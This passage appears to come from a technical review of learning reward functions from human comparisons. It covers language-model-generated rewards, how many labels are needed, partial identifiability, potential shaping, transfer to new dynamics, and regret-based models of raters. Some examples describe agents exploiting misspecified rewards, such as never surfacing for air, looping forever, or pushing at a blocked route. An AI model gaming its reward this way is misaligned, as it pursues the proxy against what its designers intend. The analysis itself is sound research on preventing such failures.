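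How episodes end also matters. Both teams hid the end of a game from the agent and, for synthetic labels, replaced it with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra shooting time was worth more than the small penalty for running out of air. The comparisons also didn't show how valuable it is to bring divers to the surface, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

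### Language models write the reward, people pick the result

The reward networks in these experiments start with random weights, so they need hundreds of comparisons to learn even basic facts about a task. A language model can write a plausible reward function for a walking robot without any comparisons. In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons to improve that first attempt.

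GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's code, and writes six reward functions. A separate agent trains on each. A person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions behind those two videos and a record of how their terms changed during training, and writes six more. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. The researchers count each round as nine comparisons and the final choice as four, for a total of 49.

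They compared this with three older methods that fit a reward network. The table gives the best older result for each task, and higher scores are better. Each figure is the best of five experiments.

| Task | Reward network, 15,000 synthetic comparisons | Reward code, no comparisons | Reward code, 49 synthetic comparisons | Reward code, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
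| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Most of the advantage over the older methods comes from the language model. On both robot hands, 30 reward functions it wrote without feedback raised the score from nearly nothing to most of its final value. People's choices helped further on Ant and Shadow Hand, but on Humanoid and Allegro Hand their contribution was far smaller than the variation between runs. The 49 comparisons required 30 full training runs, and participants had to wait several hours between rounds.

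Comparisons made more of a difference when the researchers asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". GPT-4's rewards mostly produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the only test is leaving the ground. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, although it never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred it to the best robot produced without feedback.

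*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps a population of reward functions. GPT-4 changes one term of a reward or combines terms from two rewards, and an agent trains on each new version. In each generation, ten people each judge 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. Their choices become Elo ratings, which determine which rewards stay in the population and are used to create new ones.

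A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies. In simulated driving, REvolve's policy was rated 1575, against 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for a policy trained on an expert-designed reward. The lead over the expert-designed reward was almost the same for a running humanoid and for a robot hand opening a door. On the Elo scale used in chess, a policy with that lead would win about 74% of comparisons. When a hand-written measure of success replaced the human judges during the search, the ratings fell by 46 to 72 points, which means the full version would win 57% to 60% of comparisons against the version without human judges. The ticked boxes may account for part of that lead. Each generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 high-end processors, and the results come from only two random seeds.

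A candidate reward can be tested without training a policy. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) keeps a set of labelled clip pairs and selects the reward code whose summed rewards over the clips agree with the most labels. Ni, Lu and Cai argue that selecting by task completion can favour a robot that drives in a nail with the hammer's handle. A neural network fitted to the same comparisons adds a second reward for whatever the code misses. CoRe outperformed earlier automated methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks and five real ones, but all its labels came from a model that interprets video rather than from people.

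Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also do without the clips. For a pandemic policy, a language model might write code that measures critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then generates hypothetical totals for these measures, and a labeler chooses the better outcome, for instance between fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and more under a looser one. The method uses these choices to fit a weight for each measure. The resulting rewards were closer to the true one than complete reward functions written by a language model. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often worked no better than giving it none. Here too, the labels came from the true reward or from a language model.

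### How many comparisons, and whose?

The systems that need the fewest labels are those in which most of the reward is already fixed. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) starts with a robot dog that can already walk at various speeds, body angles and gaits. When a user asks for, say, a "playful" walk, GPT-4 proposes four versions and the user ranks them. The program then has to fit only five numbers. In a trial with five people, users preferred the result to the alternatives about 77% of the time. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants made six comparisons per task to set the weights of a few known features, such as the length of a robot arm's path and how much of it passes over electronics.

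| Work | What the comparisons determine | Comparisons per task | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | A reward network | 700 | People, with synthetic labels alongside |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | A reward network | 5,500 | People, with synthetic labels alongside |
| Ibarz and colleagues | A reward network, with demonstrations | Up to 6,800 | Mostly synthetic |
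| Yu and colleagues | A choice among reward programs | 49 | Mostly synthetic, with seven people in smaller trials |
| Hazra and colleagues | A choice among reward programs | 200 per generation, for seven generations | People |
| Clark and colleagues | Five numbers | 6, from ranking four walks | Synthetic for accuracy tests, five people in the live trial |
| *CRED* | Weights on a few features | 6 | People |

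These counts are a poor guide to human effort. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons of short clips take less than an hour. REvolve's 1,400 comparisons would take about 14 hours, even if the two videos in each pair played side by side.

The source of the labels matters more. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from human preferences generates the labels from a known reward because hiring people is too expensive. Tests with human labels tend to be small. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 500 comparisons on each of two simulated tasks.

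Synthetic labels can be a reasonable substitute for human ones on average, but results on individual tasks can still differ widely. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven sets of fixed comparisons. The two scores were within seven points of each other on six of the sets, but on the seventh, a walking task, the score fell from 108 with synthetic labels to 91 with human ones.

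Some researchers use programs in place of human raters and try to make them err as people do. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on scripted users with different preferences and alters 16% or 28% of their labels. This may imitate people pressing the wrong key fairly well, but it is less likely to reproduce consistent errors like those in Pong, where the raters rewarded hitting the ball over winning the point.

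## How much can comparisons reveal about a reward, even with unlimited data?

More labels and more careful raters would have helped in most of these experiments. But suppose raters judged each clip by its summed reward, chose with exactly the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, and answered every possible question any number of times. More than one reward would still fit their answers perfectly. These conditions are ideal, since real data are finite and real people may not judge clips this way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines this problem, called partial identifiability, as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

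In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards remain possible given several common kinds of data. They assume a finite number of states and actions and a known discount γ below 1. They also assume that the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state and action, and this dependence on s′ matters a great deal.

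### When ambiguity is harmless

Let R* be the true reward and f(R*) the data it produces, such as the complete list of preference probabilities. A learner that fits the data perfectly learns some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), and the data give no reason to prefer R* to R′.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Let g(R) be what somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every R′,

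f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

Suppose the data fit both R and 2R as the reward. Both have the same best policy, so a designer who wants only that policy can use either. But if training adds a fixed penalty for moving away from a starting language model, the two rewards give different policies.

The environment is part of g, so a learned reward can be good enough for the feeding robot in the setting where raters judged the robot, but useless after someone fits a longer spoon.

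### Comparing a step with nothing

The most informative data that Skalse and colleagues analyze are noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, which are clips of any length, including zero steps. They prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, meaning every move from s to s′ under action a that the dynamics allow.

The proof compares a single step with the empty clip. The empty clip has a total of 0, so if we set the rater's reliability factor to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

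P(step preferred to nothing) = exp R(s, a, s′) / (exp R(s, a, s′) + 1)

and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = log( P / (1 − P) )

A step's reward is 1 if raters prefer the step to nothing 73.1% of the time, 0 if they are split evenly, and −1 if they prefer it 26.9% of the time. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined, which is harmless in the same environment because those transitions never happen there.

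### Why mistakes carry information

This result depends on raters sometimes choosing the worse clip. If they never made mistakes, their answers would show which total is larger but not by how much.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose the best action. An agent can take a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or in a loss of 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. In both cases, a rater who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the agent cannot learn whether to gamble from any number of these comparisons.

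With Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of a rater's mistakes reveals how much the win is worth. A rater with a reliability factor of 1 would choose the safe result over a win worth 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win worth 9 about once in 8,000. Telling these rates apart would take an impractical number of comparisons. A much less reliable rater, with a factor of 0.1, would choose the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9, and a few thousand comparisons could be enough to detect that difference.

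Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch". Skalse and colleagues warn that the result holds only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. If people err for some other reason, such as pressing the wrong key, we can infer little about the size of the gap from the error rate.

The failure can occur even without randomness in the environment. Suppose an agent can reach the end of a maze in one direct step, for a reward of −2, or by a detour of two steps with equal rewards. Error-free comparisons of single steps show that each detour step is better than the direct one. This is true whether each detour step has a reward of −0.5, which makes the detour the better route, or −1.5, which makes the direct route better.

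Ties can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. A tie between those two clips determines the ratio of the rewards, but not their scale. In other environments, error-free answers are consistent with any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zeros at zero.

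A more dependable remedy is to ask about gambles directly. For example, a rater could compare the safe result with an even chance of the win or the loss. Answers to all such questions determine the best policy, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

### The missing zero point

Raters usually compare two clips of equal length and are never asked whether a movement of the spoon is better than nothing. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step therefore changes none of the preference probabilities, so the reward's zero point is arbitrary.

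Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if every trajectory from a given state has the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. But it can reverse the task if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world with a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If we add 2 to each reward, every step earns +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. A constant can also make an agent end an episode too soon. If a walking robot earns +1 for each step and a fall ends the episode, subtracting 2 makes each step earn −1, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

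In grid worlds where episodes can end, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they fixed the zero point. This held for both synthetic and human preferences. They fixed the zero point by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward of exactly 0 per step. For this to work, the data must include clips in which the episode ends before the clip does. Adding a constant c to the reward for every ordinary step raises the total of a three-step clip by 3c, but by only c if the episode ends after the first step. The constant therefore changes the predicted preferences, so the data can determine it.

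This solution assumes that raters value the time after an ending at 0. A carer might value it more than that, because a robot that finished early could go and wash up. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and that fixing the value at 0 adds knowledge about the task that the comparisons do not contain.

The mean-zero rewards that Christiano and colleagues used were safe in their fixed-length episodes, but could cause trouble if someone reused them where episodes vary in length. An agent that can keep earning above-average rewards, which are positive when the mean is zero, would gain by delaying the end of the episode, even if nobody wants it to.

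### Potential shaping

If raters compare complete trajectories instead of clips, a larger family of rewards fits the data. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and is 0 in states where the episode has ended. Then define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

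[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at each later step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total for a complete trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the trajectory starts.

For the feeding robot, let Φ be 10 when the spoon is at the patient's mouth and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Moving the spoon to the mouth earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each further step there brings a penalty of 10 − 9 = 1. If the robot holds the spoon there forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which exactly cancels the bonus. But a hand-written bonus for every step near the mouth keeps adding reward as long as the spoon stays there.

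Comparisons between complete trajectories with the same start therefore reveal nothing about Φ. If raters also compare trajectories with different starts, shaping goes undetected only if Φ has the same value at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine everything about the reward except this kind of shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions, which no trajectory from a starting state includes.

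Comparisons of short clips reveal more about the reward than comparisons of complete trajectories. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is not yet negligible when a clip ends, so shaping changes the comparison between a clip that ends at the mouth and one that ends elsewhere.

The zero-point problem is closely related to shaping. In a task without endings, adding a constant to the reward is a harmless case of shaping, because a potential with the same value k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step. When episodes can end, the potential must be 0 after the ending, so adding a constant to the steps before it is no longer shaping, and the guarantee that the best policies stay the same no longer applies.

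### New dynamics and new discounts

The cancellation depends only on which states a trajectory passes through, not on how likely those states were, so shaping remains harmless under any dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result about gambles between trajectories with the same start. Two rewards rank all such gambles the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

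A new discount usually breaks the cancellation, because the shaping terms contain the old one. If the reward was shaped with γ₁ and the agent now uses γ₂, the total for a trajectory changes by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part depends on what the agent does. In the spoon example, an agent with γ₂ = 0.8 still receives the bonus of 9 for reaching the mouth, but the discounted penalties for staying there now add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, so holding the spoon at the mouth forever gains 5. With γ₂ = 0.99, the penalties add up to 99, and the same behavior loses 90. Φ can be as large as we like, so even a small change in the discount can outweigh everything else in the reward.

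A constant potential is still harmless in a task without endings, and the discount is irrelevant if the agent's actions never affect the next state, but these exceptions don't cover most tasks. Changing the discount is also common. Knox and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower discount factor than the task has. They add that one-step clips contain no information about the discount, since discounting affects only later steps. Anyone who stores a learned reward for reuse should therefore store the discount with it.

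### What is enough for the same environment

The table summarises what unlimited data leave open if the environment and discount stay the same.

| Data | What stays open | Do the data determine the best policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of equal-length clips | At least a constant added to every step | Not always, if behaviour affects when episodes end |
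| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starts; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except order and zeros; rewards of impossible transitions | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles between complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starts; scale; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
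| The policy of an expert who chooses worse actions less often | Shaping; any change that keeps each action's average reward | Yes |
| The policy of a perfect expert who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |

For noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) adds the condition that raters can observe everything relevant. In the feeding robot example, this condition is not met if raters cannot see how hard the spoon presses.

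In theory, then, comparisons are good enough for their original purpose, which is to train a policy in the environment where people made them.

### Why demonstrations do not guarantee transfer

Expert demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that have the same average over the possible next states, because an expert chooses an action before knowing its result. Comparisons partly avoid this weakness. Suppose that after a certain movement of the robot's arm, the food stays on the spoon with probability 0.9 and falls off with probability 0.1. The true reward is 1 if it stays and −4 if it falls, which averages 0.5. A reward of −9 for keeping the food and 86 for dropping it also averages 0.5 (−8.1 + 8.6), so an expert would act the same way under either reward.

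With a shallower spoon, the food falls off with probability 0.2. The true reward of the movement now averages 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, while the other reward averages −7.2 + 17.2 = 10. A robot trained on the other reward would readily make the movement.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen everywhere at once. Let τ₁ be the dynamics during reward learning, τ₂ the dynamics during later use, and L(s, a) any function at all. For any true reward, there is another reward with two properties:

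- Under τ₁, every action in every state has the same average reward as under the true reward.
- Under τ₂, the average reward is L(s, a) wherever the two dynamics differ.

For each state and action, the proof needs next-state rewards that satisfy two equations, as with the spoon:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.5
0.8x + 0.2y = 10

where x is the reward for keeping the food and y the reward for dropping it. Two different probability distributions always give equations that have a solution. Since L can be anything, the learned reward could favour any behaviour in the part of the environment that changed.

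The theorem covers all data that depend on the reward only through the Q-function, which gives the expected return for taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. That includes demonstrations by perfect experts, and by imperfect experts who behave as either of the two standard models describes. The theorem holds however small the change in dynamics is.

However, this is a worst case. The theorem shows that the data do not rule out such rewards, but a learner might never choose them. Smaller changes in the chance of dropping the food also require more extreme rewards. If that chance rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, an average reward of 10 requires a reward of −94.5 for keeping the food and 855.5 for dropping it. A network with a penalty on large weights would probably learn more moderate rewards, but because of the penalty rather than anything the expert did.

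### What comparisons escape, and what they don't

Raters see which outcome occurred, so if they compare a clip in which the food stays on the spoon with one in which it falls, their answers rule out a reward of −9 for keeping it and 86 for dropping it. Noisy comparisons of all fragments determine the reward of each possible outcome separately, so the learned reward stays correct when the probabilities of those outcomes change.

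The protection ends when the new dynamics produce outcomes that were impossible before. This is especially serious in deterministic environments, such as physics simulators without added randomness, where each action has only one possible result. If an action now has a different result, no rater could have seen that transition during training, so any reward for it fits the data. Skalse and colleagues' theorem then applies in full to comparisons.

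A grid world from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates both cases. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the edges wrap around. In the slippery version, choosing "right" moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. In the other version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

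Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move straight or diagonally right and −1 for any move straight or diagonally left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite values for the corresponding leftward moves. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" averages 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and an expert would behave identically under both. On the grid without slipping, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

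Comparisons on the slippery grid would easily separate the two rewards, because raters would see both straight and diagonal moves and could say which they prefer. But if raters see only the grid without slipping, diagonal moves never appear, so the comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those moves. If the learned reward is then used on the slippery grid, where two-thirds of rightward moves are diagonal, the rewards for those diagonal moves depend on how the network extrapolates.

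A longer spoon has the same effect in a deterministic simulator, because turning the same joint by the same amount from the same position now moves the food to a different place.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. If we allow only rewards of the form R(s, a), we can't raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another.

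Christiano and colleagues' reward model takes an observation and an action, so it has this form. The restriction removes some ambiguity, but it can do so by ruling out the correct reward. Suppose a joint movement that put food in the patient's mouth with the old spoon pushes the new, longer spoon into the throat. A reward that depends only on the arm's starting position and the movement is the same in both cases.

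Demonstrations remain ambiguous even with such rewards. An expert's behaviour doesn't change if we replace R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E is the average over next states. This looks like ordinary shaping, but the average depends on the training dynamics, so the terms need not cancel under new ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, demonstrations leave open exactly this kind of change, together with changes in places the expert never goes. The proof also covers continuous states and actions, such as joint angles.

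Rewards on states alone, R(s), are more promising for reuse. If training covers every state and raters compare all possible fragments, their answers determine one number per state. New dynamics change how the agent moves between states but not each state's reward, so the learned reward still applies, even in a deterministic environment. A state-only reward also rules out most shaping, because the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state. The exception is when all possible next states from s have the same potential.

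However, the true reward must also depend only on the state. On the wrapped grid, a reward that depends only on the agent's cell cannot represent "move right". We could make the agent's last move part of the state, but then a diagonal move leads to a state that never occurred on the non-slip grid, so the reward is again undetermined. For the feeding robot, the state would have to include the force on the patient's lip, and training would have to include the forces that a longer spoon produces.

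### Evidence from several environments

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data under more than one set of dynamics. Their first theorem implies that this helps with comparisons, because each new environment makes more transitions possible and raters can then judge them. If raters compare clips made with short and long spoons, their answers constrain the reward for both.

Research on this idea has mostly used demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations from at least two experts, who share a reward but act under different dynamics, produce a reward that works under any dynamics. An earlier condition, which assumed complete knowledge of the experts' policies, required only that the two sets of dynamics differ in the right way. With a finite number of demonstrations,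 they must also differ by enough, which the paper measures by the angles between them. With one expert, the paper guarantees transfer only to small changes in the dynamics, and only for a narrower class of rewards than Skalse and colleagues allow, because their theorem rules out any such guarantee for rewards that can depend freely on the next state.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program tries each available set of dynamics in turn, then asks the expert to demonstrate under the one that should provide the most information about the reward. This took substantially fewer demonstrations than choosing the dynamics without regard to information. Under dynamics that were not available for demonstrations, an error remains in any aspect of the reward that the demonstrations did not cover. The study used only environments with few enough states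 to list in a table, and rewards that are weighted sums of features.

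## Do people's comparisons express a reward, or advice for one particular environment?

The results on comparisons in the previous section assume that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it. Suppose the feeding robot gets a reward of 1 for each mouthful, and a rater compares two clips too short to include a mouthful. In the first clip the spoon moves towards the patient's mouth, and in the second it moves away. Both have a partial return of 0, so under this assumption the rater should be indifferent, but most people would surely choose the first, in which the robot is making progress.

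A rater who chooses that way is judging the movement by what it will lead to in this environment after the clip ends. With a longer spoon, turning this joint may no longer be good, even though getting food into the mouth still is.

### Two accounts of what a rater judges

The partial-return account is the Bradley–Terry formula used so far, in which the probability of choosing clip A depends on R(A) − R(B), the difference between the two clips' summed rewards.

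*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge the agent's decisions instead. Let V\*(s) be the best return the agent can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return it can expect if it takes action a and makes the best choices afterwards. The difference A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Segment regret adds up these shortfalls over a clip:

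regret(clip) = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

If every action has only one possible result, the sum simplifies to

regret(clip) = V\*(start) − (R(clip) + V\*(end))

This is the best total reward available when the clip starts, minus both the reward the agent collects during the clip, R(clip), and the best total it can still get afterwards. The partial-return account uses only R(clip).

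Suppose an agent in a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start in the same cell and last two steps, one heading for the goal and the other heading away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula predicts that people's answers will split evenly. But each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip heading for the goal.

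The accounts also differ in how they treat luck. A rater who follows partial return prefers a clip of someone winning the lottery to a clip of someone who never bought a ticket. A rater who follows segment regret has the opposite preference, because buying the ticket was a bad decision whatever the draw. The two accounts predict the same preferences if chance plays no part and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

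### What people did in a delivery game

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested which formula describes people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The workers learned that reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, while a coin earned $1 and a roadblock cost $1. They drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of 143 people, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

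The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate both statistics for every clip and see which better predicted people's answers. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for segment regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 56% for the answer that people chose. Regret did better than partial return, but both predicted individual answers poorly.

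A more flexible formula gave separate weights to the three parts of segment regret, which are the value of the start, the rewards in the clip and the value of the end. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and pure regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards it collected on the way, and gave its starting position about half the weight that the regret formula assumes.

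The choice of formula also affected the rewards learned from these answers. With about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With 90 or fewer, the regret formula did so more often. Without the early-ending clips that determine the zero point, the partial-return formula's policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The regret formula's policy still scored 0.999.

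### Why the usual method works anyway

If people judge decisions, the usual method rests on a false assumption, yet developers have used it to train robots, game players and chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips predict the raters' answers. If raters judge by partial return, those numbers are rewards. If they judge by segment regret, the same program and loss produce the optimal advantage, because segment regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. The developer then trains an agent on the optimal advantage, believing it is a reward.

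In the original environment, this does no harm if the fit is exact. No action has an advantage above 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total. An agent that always takes the best action collects exactly 0, and any worse action lowers its total. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward.

Training can even go faster when the optimal advantage is used as the reward. With the true reward, an agent in the delivery game gets −1 for nearly every move and has to discover which moves eventually lead to the destination. The optimal advantage immediately shows whether a move was right, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead and the discount factor no longer matters. Knox and colleagues fitted advantages to 100,000 error-free synthetic comparisons in each of 100 grids. A standard learning algorithm needed less experience with these fitted advantages than with the true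 reward. An agent that skipped reinforcement learning and took the action with the highest fitted advantage did better still.

The same argument applies to how developers train chatbots. They usually train each response as if it ended the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score measures only a response's immediate reward. But if raters already consider how a response will affect the rest of the conversation, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this view. It uses negative regret as the score and updates the language model directly, much as Direct Preference Optimization does.

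### A blocked route

An advantage already accounts for an action's consequences under one particular set of dynamics. An invented example, not taken from the papers, shows how this can go wrong when the dynamics change.

Each step gives a reward of −1. From the start, a left route reaches the goal in two steps and a right route in four. The best returns are −2 for going left and −4 for going right, so the optimal advantage is 0 for left and −2 for right. Somebody then blocks the left route after its first step, and an agent that tries to continue stays where it is.

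| Decision | True reward | Old advantage | Correct advantage after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left from the start | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Go right from the start | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Continue left after the first step | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Turn back after the first step left | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A new agent trained on the old advantages goes left and pushes at the obstacle forever, because that gives a total of 0 and going right gives −2. With the true reward, the agent goes right, because the right route gives a total of −4 and pushing gives −1 at every step forever.

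Potential shaping does not change the best policies under any dynamics, and the optimal advantage looks like the true reward shaped with V\* as the potential. But the advantage assumes the next state from before the block. Continuing left used to move the agent from a state with value −1 to the goal, with value 0, and this gain of 1 cancelled the step's reward of −1. After the block there is no gain. Shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches would give −1 + (−1) − (−1) = −1 for each push, and the agent would soon stop pushing. The frozen advantage still gives 0 for each push because it includes the old gain.

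If people judge by segment regret, their comparisons also lose their advantage over demonstrations, because that advantage came from raters responding to the outcomes they saw. Segment regret ignores luck and depends on the reward only through Q\*, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem about changed dynamics applies to these comparisons just as it does to demonstrations.

Using the correct formula does not fully solve this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited comparisons based on segment regret determine the best policies, even if raters never make mistakes and episodes vary in length. Segments with zero regret rank highest, and together they contain every best action. But the guarantee covers only the environment where people made the comparisons. If we use the optimal advantage as a reward, the best total from every state is 0, so the advantage of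 each action under this new reward equals the reward itself. The true reward and its optimal advantage therefore produce the same segment regrets, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

Something else, such as a restriction on the form of the reward, has to rule out the advantage. In the delivery game, the learned reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as whether the van had reached a coin or a roadblock. Six weights can't store the advice "go left from this cell". This may be why the researchers found no significant difference between the partial-return formula and the other formula when they tried rewards learned from people on 100 other grids with the same true reward. A neural network that takes the agent's position as input could store such advice.

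### Errors that make an agent stay or leave

A fitted advantage is never exact, even when the environment stays the same. The best action in a state might get 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. If the values around a loop of states add up to a positive total, the agent can repeat the loop forever and has no reason to end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode in whatever way it can, because its total keeps falling the longer it stays.

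Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 grids of at most ten cells. In 60, the best policy was to finish, and in 30 it was to keep moving forever. A program made the comparisons according to segment regret. The researchers compared an agent trained with the fitted advantage as its reward to one that took the action with the highest advantage. They used the total reward of the most rewarding loop, and whether the best policy was to finish, to predict which agent would do better.

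The two agents differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, so mistaking the advantage for a reward made no difference in 93% of them. Of those 75 runs, 73 fitted the prediction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. However, the researchers could not explain what makes the loops in a given run positive or negative, so a designer can't predict which behavior the agent will favor.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in the conference version of the paper. They stress that in tasks of varying length, the mistaken use works only if the data include clips that continue past the end of an episode, which is uncommon in practice. Such clips push the best advantage in each state close to 0 but not all the way, and an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

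### How far to trust the regret account

Under the regret formula, raters would have to know the best possible behaviour from every state in the clip to calculate V\*. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires understanding all the environment's dynamics, and proposes a compromise in which raters need to understand only what follows from the policy they are judging. The delivery game was a fairly tough test of raters' understanding, since its designers made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out. But its players had just learned the rules and practised, so they had much more information than someone who watches a robot hand with twenty joints for two seconds.

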